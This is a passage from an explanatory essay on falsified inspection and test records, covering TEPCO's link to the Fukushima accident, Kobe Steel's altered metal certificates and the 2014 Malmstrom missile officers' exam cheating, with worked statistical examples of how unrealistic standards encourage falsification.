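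The defence therefore holds only in the sense that no accident followed. For several of the falsified items, nobody made the check needed to support it, and the vessel failed the leak tests.

### The falsifications and the 2011 accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi. The water knocked out the power supplies that ran the cooling, and the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. These units were among the reactors with falsified records, but that alone does not show that the falsification contributed to the meltdowns.

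The official inquiries did not find a physical connection between the meltdowns and the cracked shrouds or the leak tests of 1991 and 1992. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident man-made, by which it meant that TEPCO and its regulators had failed to prepare for a large earthquake and tsunami. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, wrote in INPO (2012) that the plants had been in good condition and their equipment well maintained before the earthquake.

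The old cracks did affect what happened at Unit 4. Inspectors first saw signs of cracking in its shroud in 1993 to 1994, and TEPCO was still omitting them from its reports in 2001. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accidents Investigation Report*, the company was replacing that shroud when the earthquake struck and had removed all the fuel from the reactor, so there was none in it to melt.

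The evidence better supports an organisational connection. The parliamentary commission criticised regulators for being too close to the industry they supervised and TEPCO for resisting outside demands on safety. Officials showed that closeness when they asked TEPCO to investigate itself and then sent it the informant's name. TEPCO's 2013 reform plan reviewed the company's earlier efforts to change its culture together with what it called a "negative spiral" in its preparation for accidents. None of this shows that honest inspection records in the 1990s would have led anyone to build a higher sea wall.

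## Kobe Steel's altered inspection data

Staff at Kobe Steel, Japan's third-biggest steelmaker, deceived customers, whereas TEPCO's staff mainly deceived a regulator. On 8 October 2017 the company admitted that its staff had falsified inspection data on aluminium and copper products. According to Fortune (2017), it had wrongly labelled about 4% of the aluminium and copper products it shipped in the year to August 2017 as meeting customers' specifications. The company at first thought the practice might go back ten years, but outside lawyers later traced it to the 1970s at two plants.

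### What a metal certificate does

Metal producers normally send a certificate, known in Japan as a mill sheet, with each batch. It lists results such as the stresses at which the metal starts to bend permanently and at which it breaks, its dimensions, and its chemical composition. Some of the required values come from public standards such as the Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS), and others from terms the customer negotiated.

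Several companies may rely on the same certificate, because a forged aluminium part can pass from the metal producer to a parts maker, then to an aircraft builder and finally to an airline. The aircraft builder's engineers decide how thick the part must be by assuming that the metal is at least as strong as the specification requires. If it is weaker, their calculation is wrong, and they cannot tell by looking at the part.

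Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018) lists affected products including castings and forgings for aircraft and trains from the Daian plant, and sheet for cars and drinks cans from the Moka plant. The Chofu works made aluminium extrusions for cars and trains, and copper strip for semiconductors and electrical terminals.

### Changed figures and invented tests

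Staff falsified certificates in two ways. They changed measured values that missed the specification, and they invented values for tests that nobody had run.

The most detailed account is Kobe Steel's full Japanese-language report (2018), which draws on an investigation by three outside lawyers. The company's five independent outside directors confirmed that the report did not unfairly omit or distort the facts, but the company wrote it and did not publish the lawyers' own findings, citing legal proceedings in North America and confidential information.

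When a batch failed a strength test at Moka, quality assurance staff were supposed to decide whether to retest it, scrap it or use it for something else. Some of them instead raised the test result in the database and released the metal. They called this *tokusai*, an industry term for shipping a substandard product with the customer's consent, although nobody had asked the customer.

A Kobe Steel subsidiary's copper tube plant in Hatano kept a spreadsheet, called the "tokusai list", which recorded the true measurements of products whose certificates staff had altered. If a new batch failed, inspectors checked whether staff had altered the figures for a similar product before. If so, the inspectors changed the new figures without asking anyone.

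Staff often invented results when a test was inconvenient or impossible to carry out. The copper plant at Chofu had agreed to report a measure of springiness that none of its machines could test, so staff calculated a value from a conversion table. The plant also could not measure the thickness of one layer of plating, so staff entered the production line's setting as if it were a measurement. In November 2010 an understaffed department at Daian decided to stop leak-testing vacuum chambers. Inspectors then produced chart paper showing that the chambers had passed, whereas TEPCO's staff had carried out the leak test that they rigged.

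Some employees did not consider what they were doing falsification. One customer wanted to know which side of its can sheet was thicker, so staff at the Moka plant measured the left, middle and right. The three figures should have risen or fallen steadily across the sheet. When they didn't, staff rearranged or changed them, following written instructions. They considered this a service to the customer and continued until February 2018, months after the company had ordered every plant to stop shipping products with altered data.

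In 2013, a new hardness tester in the machinery division gave lower readings than the old one, and a manager had staff add the difference to every new reading. Adjusting for a change of instrument can be justified, but someone has to establish which instrument is right and tell the customer about the adjustment.

These are the main sites in the aluminium and copper business, with the earliest date Kobe Steel gave for falsification at each. The last column totals the customers announced in October 2017 and those found later.

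| Site | Products | Falsification began by | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moka | Aluminium sheet for cans and cars | 1970s | 57 + 7 |
| Chofu, extrusions | Aluminium parts for cars and trains | Late 1970s | 34 |
| Daian | Aluminium parts for aircraft and trains | 1982 or 1983 | 67 + 4 |
| Chofu, copper | Strip for semiconductors and terminals | Early 1990s | 38 + 2 |
| Shinko Metal Products | Copper alloy tubes and moulds | Early 1990s | 176 + 29 |
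| Hatano | Copper tubes for air conditioning | About 1994 | 23 + 88 |

### Why the quality departments took part

Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) describes people in production, quality control and quality assurance altering data or helping to do so. A manufacturer normally separates these departments so that one can catch another's mistakes. Production makes the metal, and quality control decides how to make and inspect it so that it meets the specification. Quality assurance is meant to be independent of both and to guarantee that the inspections are genuine.

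Kobe Steel staff could alter inspection data because they had access to the records. Depending on the plant, the staff who collected test data could change it, as could production or quality assurance staff once it was in the system. Managers could ask for permission to edit data or grant it to themselves. Inspectors often wrote results down by hand, and someone else typed up the certificate. In some places one person did the same job alone for years, so no successor had the chance to notice anything odd.

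Quality assurance was independent mostly in name. At the affected plants, it was in the same department as quality control, contrary to Japan Iron and Steel Federation guidelines, and that department reported to production. Employees seldom moved between plants, but some moved between production and quality jobs at the same plant. Some employees who had altered figures early in their careers later supervised the people altering them.

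Falsification at the Daian plant continued despite internal objections. Managers in the casting section had been typing false strength figures at a terminal in the quality assurance office. Around 2009, the plant manager told staff that the practice had to stop, and the employee who handled the certificates also asked to stop altering them. The casting section then connected a terminal in its own office to the certificate system and entered the false figures there.

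Kobe Steel sorted the cases by who was involved and how long they lasted. It called a case "individual" if one person had acted with no trace of orders from above or help from another department. In a "group" case, people from several departments took part or a direct supervisor had given open or implied instructions. Either kind also counted as "long period" if it lasted more than five years.

In seven cases at the aluminium and copper plants in Japan, groups of people falsified data over a long period. These cases account for 397 of the 525 customers in the company's first count, or about three quarters. In the iron and steel business, all but one of the cases were attributed to individuals. This attribution may understate how many people were involved, because implied instructions leave little evidence. But the contrast between the two businesses is large, and it suggests that falsification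 had become part of the job in aluminium and copper.

### How a stricter standard led to false figures

Some plants, including Moka, set internal standards stricter than their customers'. These were meant to alert managers to a problem while the metal still met the customer's specification. Managers could then improve the process or ask the customer to relax the specification.

However, the plants also used the internal standard to decide what they could ship. As customers tightened their requirements, some products became almost impossible to make to the internal standard, and staff began to alter the inspection data.

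An invented example shows how much good metal such a rule can block. Suppose the strength of a plant's aluminium is normally distributed, with a mean of 300 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. The customer requires at least 280, and the plant's internal minimum is 290.

| Strength | Share of output | Good enough for the customer? | May the plant ship it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 280 | 2.3% | No | No |
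| 280 to 290 | 13.6% | Yes | No |
| Above 290 | 84.1% | Yes | Yes |

The customer's limit is two standard deviations below the mean, so about 2.3% of the metal fails it. The internal limit is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 15.9% fails. Out of 1,000 coils, the plant has to hold back 159, although 136 of them meet the customer's limit.

A clerk who changes 285 to 291 on one of those 136 certificates has falsified a record, but the customer still gets metal that meets the specification, so the clerk can easily come to see the internal limit as a formality. The same edit can turn 275 into 291, which hides a coil that is too weak to meet the specification. The false figures also remove the early warning that the internal standard was meant to provide, because results between 280 and 290 no longer appear in the records.

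If the customer raises its minimum to 290 and the plant keeps its margin of 10, the internal minimum becomes 300 and half the output falls below it.

The underlying problem in the example is poor process capability, meaning how reliably a process meets a specification given its normal variation. A common index divides the distance between the mean and the limit by three standard deviations:

(300 − 280) ÷ (3 × 10) = 0.67

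Many manufacturers aim for a capability index of at least 1.33. The plant could reach that by raising the mean strength to 320 or halving the standard deviation to 5. Only about three coils in 100,000 would then fail the customer's limit. Either change would probably cost money, which the plant could avoid by editing the test results.

Internal standards don't fully explain what happened at Moka, because the alterations the lawyers described there mostly involved metal that had failed the customer's own specification. Kobe Steel says that people who got used to ignoring an impossible internal standard also came to take the customer's specification less seriously. This is plausible but hard to test so long afterwards.

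A more direct cause was that plants accepted orders they could not reliably fill and, according to the full report, did so without checking that they could make the product consistently. Head office judged each business largely on profit, and the aluminium and copper business had long struggled to contribute its share. In December 2013 a manager at Chofu heard that two copper products for one customer were failing the conductivity requirement at an extremely high rate. A plant that scrapped all its failures would have delivered late and risked claims for damages, lost orders and possibly closure.

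Staff sometimes asked customers to relax a specification, but few agreed once they had signed a contract. In other cases staff didn't ask because they feared that doing so would expose years of altered data or give the customer a reason to demand a lower price. By then the affected products made up several per cent of the business's annual sales, which made it even harder to admit the alterations.

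### What executives knew

Kobe Steel's (2018) English summary of the investigation linked the falsification to five current or former executives, all from the aluminium and copper business. Two serving executives had learned of it while working at the plants and had not told the head of the business. Two former executives had taken part in it before they were promoted. The fifth learned of it in April 2017.

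The full report identifies the officers only by letters. "Officer F" altered data at Moka in about 1983 and told subordinates to do so in the early 1990s, then rose to run the whole aluminium and copper business. "Officer B", the Daian manager, said in about 2009 that the alterations had to stop, but the lawyers found no sign that B took any practical step to stop them. B later managed Moka, learned that data on sheet for cars had been altered, and did nothing there either.

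Plant managers could also learn about the practice from routine figures. The manager of the Moka plant at the time of the investigation had received the "tokusai rate" at budget meetings every six months. This rate was the share of products that staff had passed in this way.

"Officer D", the executive who found out about the falsification in April 2017, had been in the post for just over three weeks. At a second meeting in May, D and the plant's managers decided to keep shipping the products because orders were tight and a sudden halt would disrupt customers. They planned to improve the process, turn down some orders and phase out the falsification by about the end of September. D received monthly progress reports but did not tell the head of the business. A sudden halt might have hurt customers, but they had no chance to decide for themselves. When head office found out at the end of August,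 the company immediately stopped shipping the affected products.

The lawyers found no evidence that executives in other businesses had known, or that the serving head of aluminium and copper had known before 30 August 2017. Senior management had received less specific warnings. Subsidiaries had been caught inventing data in 2006 and 2008, and the company treated each case as a local problem. The Economist's *Kobe Steel admits falsifying data on 20,000 tonnes of metal* reports that the company also ignored at least one whistleblower.

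### The internal check and the interference at Chofu

The falsification began to come to light in June 2016, when Kobe Steel learned that another subsidiary, a maker of stainless steel wire, had broken the law on JIS standards. Head office began auditing compliance with customers' specifications in April 2017, and in August it asked the whole group to examine a year of shipments. The aluminium and copper business started its examination early and found altered data before the end of the month.

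The company called this exercise a self-inspection, although no regulator was relying on it. At 100 sites, staff compared the customer's specification with the plant's test instructions, and the certificate with the original test data. People who had worked on the original tests were not to take part, as far as possible.

Staff at the Chofu extrusion plant did not follow the instructions on what to report. Kobe Steel announced this on 20 October 2017 and handed the investigation to the three lawyers on 26 October. In its November report, the company wrote that the interference had made it aware of the limits of its own check.

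Like TEPCO's review of its paperwork in 2003, this check could not reveal a falsification if all the records agreed. In about August 2017, managers told the president of Shinko Metal Products, a subsidiary, that inspectors had for years been recording water-pressure tests on tubes without carrying them out. The president left this out of the company's return, reasoning that the comparison would show nothing because the original data were also false. At another subsidiary, an employee who had altered the results of water-treatment tests wrote a new, truthful report during the recheck and pretended that it was the one the customer had received.

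### How many customers received the products

Kobe Steel had announced 525 affected customers by 26 October 2017, and the lawyers' investigation added 163. Kageyama, in *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal*, calls these cases of misconduct, but they are counts of customers, and one case could affect a single customer or more than a hundred.

The two figures add up to 688, but some press reports gave a total of just over 600. The difference is probably due to double counting. Kobe Steel states in a footnote that both figures are cumulative, so a company that bought sheet from Moka and forgings from Daian would be counted twice. The lower total would then be the number of separate companies.

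Both totals understate the extent of the falsification, which went on for more than four decades at Moka, because the systematic search covered only shipments from September 2016 to August 2017. In that year Kobe Steel's own plants shipped about 19,300 tonnes of affected aluminium sheet and extrusions, 2,030 tonnes of copper strip and 19,400 aluminium castings and forgings.

### "No complaints" as evidence of safety

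Many of the employees believed they were doing no harm. They worked closely with customers, sometimes developing products with them, and felt they knew what the customer needed. The full report lists some of their reasons: test results always vary a little, nobody had complained, and customer specifications, unlike public standards, were not absolutely binding. At Moka, employees who altered data learned from their predecessors roughly how far a product could miss the specification before the customer would complain.

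This has some merit. Designers allow for uncertainty, and a small shortfall in strength uses up only part of the allowance. If a part carries at most 187 megapascals and the metal can bear 280, the safety factor is about 1.5. If the metal can bear only 270, the factor is still about 1.44.

The safety checks also mostly supported the employees. Kobe Steel conceded that, as a maker of materials, it could not easily judge the effect on finished products, so it gave customers the true data, or estimates where it had none, and asked them to assess their own products. By 6 March 2018 it counted the checks as complete for 520 of the first 525 customers and 129 of the other 163, though it said the degree of completion varied somewhat. Of the 34 checks outstanding in the second group, 28 concerned Shinko Metal Products. According to Collision Repair, a trade magazine, Toyota confirmed that its aluminium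 plates from Kobe Steel met its safety and durability standards. Nobody has publicly linked an accident or injury to the metal with falsified data.

But a lack of complaints was poor evidence at the time. A customer will soon notice a warped sheet that jams a press, but is much less likely to notice a forging that is 5% too weak, because the part will look and behave normally until it bears an unusual load or has been in service for many years. Certificates also discourage customers from testing the metal, so false ones help produce the lack of complaints that staff took as approval.

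The employees also did not know how much of the safety margin they could safely use. A designer may have counted on it to cover rough handling, corrosion or an error in estimating the load. If several suppliers each quietly use a little of the same margin, none of them can tell how much is left.

The later checks make it likely that most of the metal from that one year was safe enough for its purpose. They can't show that the people who altered the certificates had good reason to think so, because the checks relied on information from customers that those people had never asked for. The evidence is weaker for older products, although customers could ask for a review of past deliveries. Many of the products, such as drinks cans and air-conditioning tubes, were unlikely to injure anyone, so the clean record is weaker evidence about the aircraft and train parts.

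### Penalties

Hiroya Kawasaki, Kobe Steel's chairman and president, stepped down. In March 2019 a court in Tachikawa, Tokyo, fined the company 100 million yen, then about $900,000, under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which forbids misleading descriptions of the quality of goods. The fine was less than 0.01% of the company's annual sales, which were well over a trillion yen.

American authorities demanded documents from Kobe Steel in October 2017 and were still investigating in March 2018. The company also faced a claim for damages in Canada, and its copper tube subsidiary lost the right to use the JIS mark on some products. Lincoln Daily News' *Kobe Steel blames data scandal on focus on profit, lack of controls* (2017) reports that fewer than ten customers were asking Kobe Steel to pay for their safety checks.

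### Remedies and the 2019 verdict

Kobe Steel first restricted access to the test databases and began recording every edit. At the aluminium and copper plants, managers had to compare each certificate with the test data before the product shipped. Kobe Steel's *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion* (2019) describes the lasting changes the company then worked on.

The largest measure was automatic recording. Test machines would send their readings straight to a server, which would lock them and check whether the product met the specification. Kobe Steel planned to automate about 1,800 machines by the end of the 2020 financial year. This should make it much harder to change a result, and harder to invent one, since a test that nobody ran would leave no reading. It gives less protection against someone who picks the best part of a sheet to test or adjusts the machine beforehand.

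The company also adopted the customer's specification as its only shipping standard and kept internal standards only to monitor how well the process was working. In the invented example, this would let the plant ship the 136 blocked coils honestly, but it would not help with the 23 that were too weak. To address that second problem, Kobe Steel began to require plants to check process capability before accepting an order, and to improve the process or negotiate an easier specification if it fell short. It also changed its investment rules, which had been based mainly on the rate of return and had made it hard to justify buying test equipment.

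Kobe Steel also separated quality assurance from production and began moving some employees between its businesses. Head office set up a quality department, which had 30 staff by March 2019 and had audited all 117 sites on its list. At least a third of the directors now had to be independent outsiders.

An outside committee of a lawyer and two professors supervised the work for a year. In March 2019 it concluded that the measures had progressed on schedule, "in the appropriate manner and with the appropriate content", a phrase it applied to nearly every measure. It had made some useful criticisms, including that small subsidiaries might not be able to afford automation and that employees needed a more reliable way to report problems.

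The verdict is better evidence that Kobe Steel was carrying out its plan than that the plan worked. The committee met 13 times and visited three sites, but otherwise relied largely on what the company told it. Most of the 1,800 machines were due for completion later, and several other measures were still under consideration. Kobe Steel had also set up the committee itself, and experiments have found that who appoints and pays auditors can affect what they report. A new committee with a majority of outside experts took over in April 2019, and the company was still publishing progress reports two years later (Kobe Steel, 2021).

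### Kanadevia and later cases

Similar practices have since come to light elsewhere in Japanese manufacturing. In 2025 the engineering group Kanadevia, formerly Hitachi Zosen, reported inappropriate conduct in several of its businesses. The investigation followed a case in its marine engine business. In one of the additional cases, welders without adequate qualifications had worked on bridges.

One company's report shows that the publicity around Kobe Steel did not expose every such practice within the next few years. A single report is not enough to tell whether falsification has become more or less common, especially as companies that search harder will find more.

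## Cheating on missile officers' exams at Malmstrom

On 15 January 2014 the United States Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing exam answers by text message. It eventually investigated 100 launch officers, about half of those at the base. The official pass mark was 90%, but officers believed that their careers depended on scoring 100%. Similarly, staff at some of Kobe Steel's plants edited results to meet an internal limit stricter than the one their customers had asked for.

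### Two officers and ten missiles

Malmstrom is one of three American bases for Minuteman III missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads to another continent. The others are F.E. Warren in Wyoming and Minot in North Dakota. In 2014 each base had a wing of 150 missiles, split among three squadrons. According to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, each squadron had five underground launch control centres, each linked to ten missiles.

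Two officers, usually in their twenties, ran each centre for 24 hours at a time. Edward Warren, who did the job at F.E. Warren from 2009 to 2013, described it in NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014). The officers waited for an order from the president and, if it came, had to launch the missiles very quickly. Until then they worked through checklists. There were hundreds, for everything from a launch to letting a maintenance crew into a silo or getting lunch.

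Every officer took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* reports that the tests covered the handling of codes, the operation of the missiles, and emergency war orders, the messages that would authorise a launch. Each wing wrote its own questions. The pass mark was 90%, which allowed three mistakes on a 30-question test. Anyone who made more had to retrain and pass another test before going back on duty. Officers also had a monthly session in a simulator, where instructors watched them carry out the same procedures.

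### How 90% became 100%

Commanders had few ways to compare their officers besides the monthly tests. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, a thesis that summarises the official investigation, points out that a shift on which everything went well left no visible result. Supervisors could tell officers apart only by their mistakes, which were easy to count on the tests.

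Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, visited all three bases in January 2014. She concluded in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014) that commanders were using the scores as the main, and perhaps the only, way to decide whom to promote, so officers regarded 95% as a failure. A lieutenant at F.E. Warren recalled in NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014) being told that a score of 90 made him "a D student".

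Promotion also let launch officers spend less time in the bunker, which gave them another reason to compete on test scores. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that an officer who became a classroom or simulator instructor went from eight 24-hour shifts a month to two.

Commanders had their own interest in the scores, which they used to show that a unit was ready for its next inspection. Inspections had become much tougher after 2007, when a bomber carried six nuclear weapons across the country by mistake. Lowther (2015) argues in *A year later* that staff cuts led to errors, which led to tighter inspections, which put still more pressure on overworked crews. Former officers told The Week, in *The Air Force still doesn't get it*, that demands for perfection had grown in recent years. One said that a decade earlier the test on missile safety procedures had been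 open-book, because nobody could memorise two thick binders of rules. Campbell's law predicts that people will corrupt a measure with this much influence on their careers.

### The odds of a perfect record

An invented officer shows how unrealistic the demand was. Suppose this officer knows the job well and answers each question correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 30 right is

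0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

so the officer scores 100% on one monthly test in about 40% of months. The chance of doing so for twelve months running is

0.40¹² ≈ 0.000017

or about 1 in 58,000. That is for only one of the three monthly tests. The chance of a perfect score on all 36 tests in a year is about 1 in 190 trillion.

The official pass mark of 27 correct answers was much more reasonable. The same officer would reach it about 99% of the time.

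| Chance of getting each question right | Passes a test (27 or more) | Scores 100% on a test | Scores 100% on twelve tests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 4% | Almost never |
| 97% | 99% | 40% | 1 in 58,000 |
| 99.8% | Almost always | 94% | 49% |

An officer would need an error rate of no more than about one question in 520 to have an even chance of twelve perfect tests in a row. This calculation is simplified, because officers had a study packet and a practice test each month and may have found some tests very easy. But a commander who saw the same officer score 100% month after month should have suspected that the questions were trivial or that someone was helping.

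The scores were also a poor basis for promotion even when no one cheated. An officer with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly can score 100% one month and 97% the next without having learned or forgotten anything.

### Answers by text message

The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident. In August 2013 it began investigating two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California over illegal drugs. Their phones contained messages to or from 11 other officers, two of whom were launch officers at Malmstrom. In early January 2014, agents on the drug case found answers to the monthly tests on a phone.

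Officials first thought the sharing took place in August and September 2013, but further analysis of the phones suggested it ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Four junior officers were at the centre of it. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that investigators nicknamed them "the librarians". The four sent answers to other officers as texts or pictures, and one text included a photograph of a classified answer. Investigators could not interview any of the four because they had all obtained lawyers.

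The Air Force's routine checks had missed the cheating. In October 2013, while officers were still sharing exam answers, the wing received a perfect score in an inspection of its nuclear safety and security, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The wing may well have deserved the score, but the inspectors evidently did not discover the cheating.

### From 34 officers to 100

The number of officers under suspicion rose twice in ten weeks, partly because investigators found more people and partly because officials were counting different things.

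| Date | Officers | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2014 | 34 | One who sent answers, 16 who received them and 17 who admitted knowing about it |
| 30 January | 92 | Everyone thought to have taken part, or to have known and not reported it |
| 27 March | 100 | Everyone investigated, including nine whom investigators had cleared |

Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to officials at a briefing published by the Department of Defense (2014). By the time 92 officers had been implicated in the cheating, the Air Force had taken nearly half of the launch officers off duty. The rest worked ten shifts a month instead of eight, with help from officers in staff jobs.

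Many news reports also used the figure "79 of 88", which comes from a separate inquiry. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, had asked another general, James Holmes, to investigate the cheating and its causes. By then the special investigators had 98 cases, of which they kept ten that involved classified material and passed the other 88 to Holmes. He found enough evidence in 79 and cleared nine officers. The 79 included officers who sent, received or asked for answers, and some who only knew about the cheating and kept quiet. In January Wilson had estimated that about 40 people were directly involved.

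The status of cases kept changing after Holmes finished. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Wilson put the final total at 100 cases. Special investigators still had nine of them, and commanders had the other 91. Nine of those 91 officers had already been cleared, which left 82 facing discipline from their commanders.

### What squadron leaders knew

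Wilson told reporters in March that the commanders at Malmstrom had been completely unaware of the cheating. But 60.2% of the launch officers who responded to the investigators' survey agreed to some degree that their squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. The investigators found it telling that another 10.4% declined to answer the question. One officer told them that cheating had gone on for years while leaders pretended it was not happening, and another called the squadron leadership "just another generation of cheaters".

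The survey recorded what officers believed about their leaders, which is weaker evidence than a leader's own messages or admissions. "Improper behaviour" could mean anything from a whispered hint to a photographed answer, and officers in trouble had a reason to spread the blame. But most of the squadron leaders had been launch officers, so they had very likely heard of the practice.

Holmes's team concluded that no commander had taken part in or known of the specific cheating at Malmstrom, but that leaders had been "tacitly condoning" help for junior officers who might otherwise fall short of a perfect score. The two findings are compatible, because a squadron commander could know that experienced officers checked their juniors' answers and still know nothing about the text messages.

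Warren told NPR how such help usually worked at F.E. Warren. Before a junior officer handed in a test, a senior one would check it and suggest another look at number 5 or 11. According to Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the investigation, several things made this seem acceptable. Officers worked in pairs with a checklist open, but took the tests alone. Nobody had given them clear rules about how much help was too much. Instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where all launch officers trained, had led some students to expect help with tests at their first posting. Senior leaders took each test together beforehand to check that it was fair, and crews saw this as leaders helping one another. The same leaders mostly stayed out of the classroom because they thought they would be disruptive.

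Squadrons also consisted mostly of lieutenants and captains, with one or two lieutenant colonels in charge and very few majors in between. Junior officers were therefore more loyal to one another than to their leaders, and had few older colleagues to ask whether a favour had become cheating.

The hints fit the idea of normalisation of deviance fairly well. Warren was "repulsed" when he first heard about the cheating from an instructor, then accepted help as a junior officer and gave it as a senior one. But he never stopped calling it cheating, and some of NPR's other sources described people hiding answers in their flight suits, who clearly knew they were breaking a rule.

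Colonel Robert Stanley, the wing commander, complained in his resignation letter that no airman had reported the cheating. James also said that a single person speaking up could have changed everything. That is probably true, but an officer who believed the squadron's leaders already knew would have seen little point and some risk in telling them.

### Did the cheating hide incompetence?

When General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's chief of staff, announced the scandal, he argued that an officer who cheated could not hide incompetence for long, because two instructors watched each crew in the simulator every month. The Air Force also ordered all its launch officers to take a new test with almost no notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers took it, of whom 95.6% passed and 21 failed.

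The Pentagon's press secretary said that this pass rate was in line with historical averages. If many weak officers had been reaching the 90% pass mark only by cheating, the rate should have dropped sharply when they had to answer without help, but it didn't.

Wilson gave the average score on the retest as 95%. If the retest had about 30 questions, like the monthly tests, an officer with a 95% chance of answering each one correctly would pass 94% of the time, close to the actual rate, but would score 100% only about once in five attempts. So the officers as a group knew enough to meet the official standard for passing, but could not have met the unofficial standard of 100% honestly. They might have done slightly better with time to study.

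The main weakness of the retest is that its overall pass rate does not show how the suspected cheats did. James told reporters that the Air Force had retested "everybody", but the 34 officers then under suspicion were suspended and did not take it. Another 58 came under suspicion in the following two weeks, and most of them were presumably still on duty and took the test. Their failure rate could be anywhere from zero, which would be better than everyone else's, to more than a third, if they accounted for all 21 failures.

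The evidence does not quite support Lowther's statement that none of the officers cheated to pass an exam. Warren told NPR that as a crew commander he had made sure that junior officers "didn't fail". He worked at a different base, but his account suggests that some officers would have failed without help.

The simulator is better evidence, because an officer there has to do the job while instructors watch. The former officers who spoke to NPR mostly agreed that crews performed well in it without cheating. In January 2014, inspectors at Minot watched 12 simulator evaluations and found no errors. But a 2013 inspection there had found some marginal simulator performances, and the base took 17 officers off duty for two months.

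The retest and the simulator sessions make it unlikely that the cheating hid widespread incompetence, but it made the scores almost useless for comparing officers. In the invented example, one officer has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. The weaker officer, taking the tests honestly, would fail about a third of them and soon be back in training. If both receive the answers by text, they score 100%, and their commander cannot tell which of them needs help or deserves promotion. Instructors also cannot see which procedures crews find difficult. Wilson acknowledged something similar when he said that fear of failure had kept officers from finding their weaknesses and working on them.

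At the January briefing, a CBS reporter asked James what the test was for, if so many people could cheat on it with no effect on safety. She replied that the retest had shown officers knew their jobs, and that the tests had become too important to their careers. This fairly explained what had gone wrong, but she was also in effect admitting that the Air Force relied on other evidence to judge its crews' competence.

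### Was it only Malmstrom?

The Air Force maintained that the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. Wilson's first argument was that each wing wrote its own test, so answers from Malmstrom would have been no use elsewhere. But officers at Minot or F.E. Warren could still have shared answers to their own tests.

His second argument was that investigators had looked for cheating at the other bases and found none. Holmes's team visited all three missile bases and held group discussions with crews. Wilson also had every launch officer in the force questioned about whether test material had been compromised, and nobody outside Malmstrom reported that it had. But 34 colleagues had just been suspended, so officers who admitted to cheating could expect to lose their clearance and perhaps their career. At Malmstrom, the most important evidence came from phones. When reporters asked whether investigators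 had done similar forensic work at the other bases, Wilson replied that people had rights and that no messages had led investigators there.

Several former officers contradicted the Air Force. NPR reached eight, who had served over several decades, and seven admitted taking part in some kind of cheating on tests. In Time's *High Plains Grifters*, former launch officers called the practice rampant, but Brian Weeden, a former launch officer, told The Week that most officers had not sought actual answers and that some had refused to exchange any information about tests. Warren's account concerns only F.E. Warren. These were not random samples, and people with something to confess may be more willing to speak to a reporter.

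The investigation found some evidence for both sides. Launch officers at Malmstrom had significantly less confidence in the integrity of testing than those at the other two bases. Fujii-Takamoto suggests this may be because the survey followed the public scandal, which could have made people at Malmstrom more willing to admit problems. On the other hand, trainees from Vandenberg went on to all three bases, and some had learned at Vandenberg to expect help. James had found the same fear of scoring below 100% everywhere she went.

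Wilson said the scandal might have happened at another base if the four officers at its centre had served there. That seems true of the texting, which investigators found evidence of only at Malmstrom. But the older habit of giving hints during a test, which left no messages for investigators to find, almost certainly existed at F.E. Warren and probably at Minot too.

### Dismissals and new tests

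On 27 March 2014 the Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions at Malmstrom, including the commanders of all three missile squadrons, and accepted Stanley's resignation. Wilson agreed with a reporter that this was basically the whole chain of command. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating, and the nine could stay in the Air Force. The investigators had faulted much more senior leaders, but the Air Force punished nobody above the wing.

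The launch officers' penalties were mostly mild. By February 2015, according to Lowther, 16 had received non-judicial punishment, which included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others had received lesser administrative penalties, and four cases were still open.

The Air Force changed the tests almost at once. The headquarters above the three wings took over writing them, and results were recorded only as pass or fail, without a score. In the invented example, pass-or-fail grading raises the officer's chance of a satisfactory result from 40% to 99%, which removes most of the temptation to cheat. The change does much less for the officer with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, who would still fail about one test in three.

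The Air Force later replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session, in which crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Texted answers are much less useful in a simulator, where crews have to carry out procedures. But the pressure could move to the simulator as well. The head of training at F.E. Warren told NPR in July 2014 that simulator performance would count for more in promotions. Wilson had already said that the old simulator sessions, intended for practice, had turned into evaluations.

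Other changes dealt with working conditions. The Air Force moved $160 million to the missile force, bought new trucks, cleaned the launch centres and funded more than 1,100 extra posts. It restored two mid-level positions in each squadron so that junior officers would have someone to turn to. Officers would spend three years on launch duty and the next three as instructors or evaluators, so that good test results would no longer get them off launch duty so early.

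Lowther returned to the three bases a year after the investigation and interviewed more than 50 people. He found a "stark contrast" with his first visit and reported that the Air Force had carried out or was carrying out 98% of the recommendations from a parallel review of morale and working conditions. This is encouraging, but Lowther gave no figures on whether officers had stopped cheating. He had also served on the investigation whose proposals he was assessing. Some experienced officers told him they feared a new commander would move the money and staff elsewhere.

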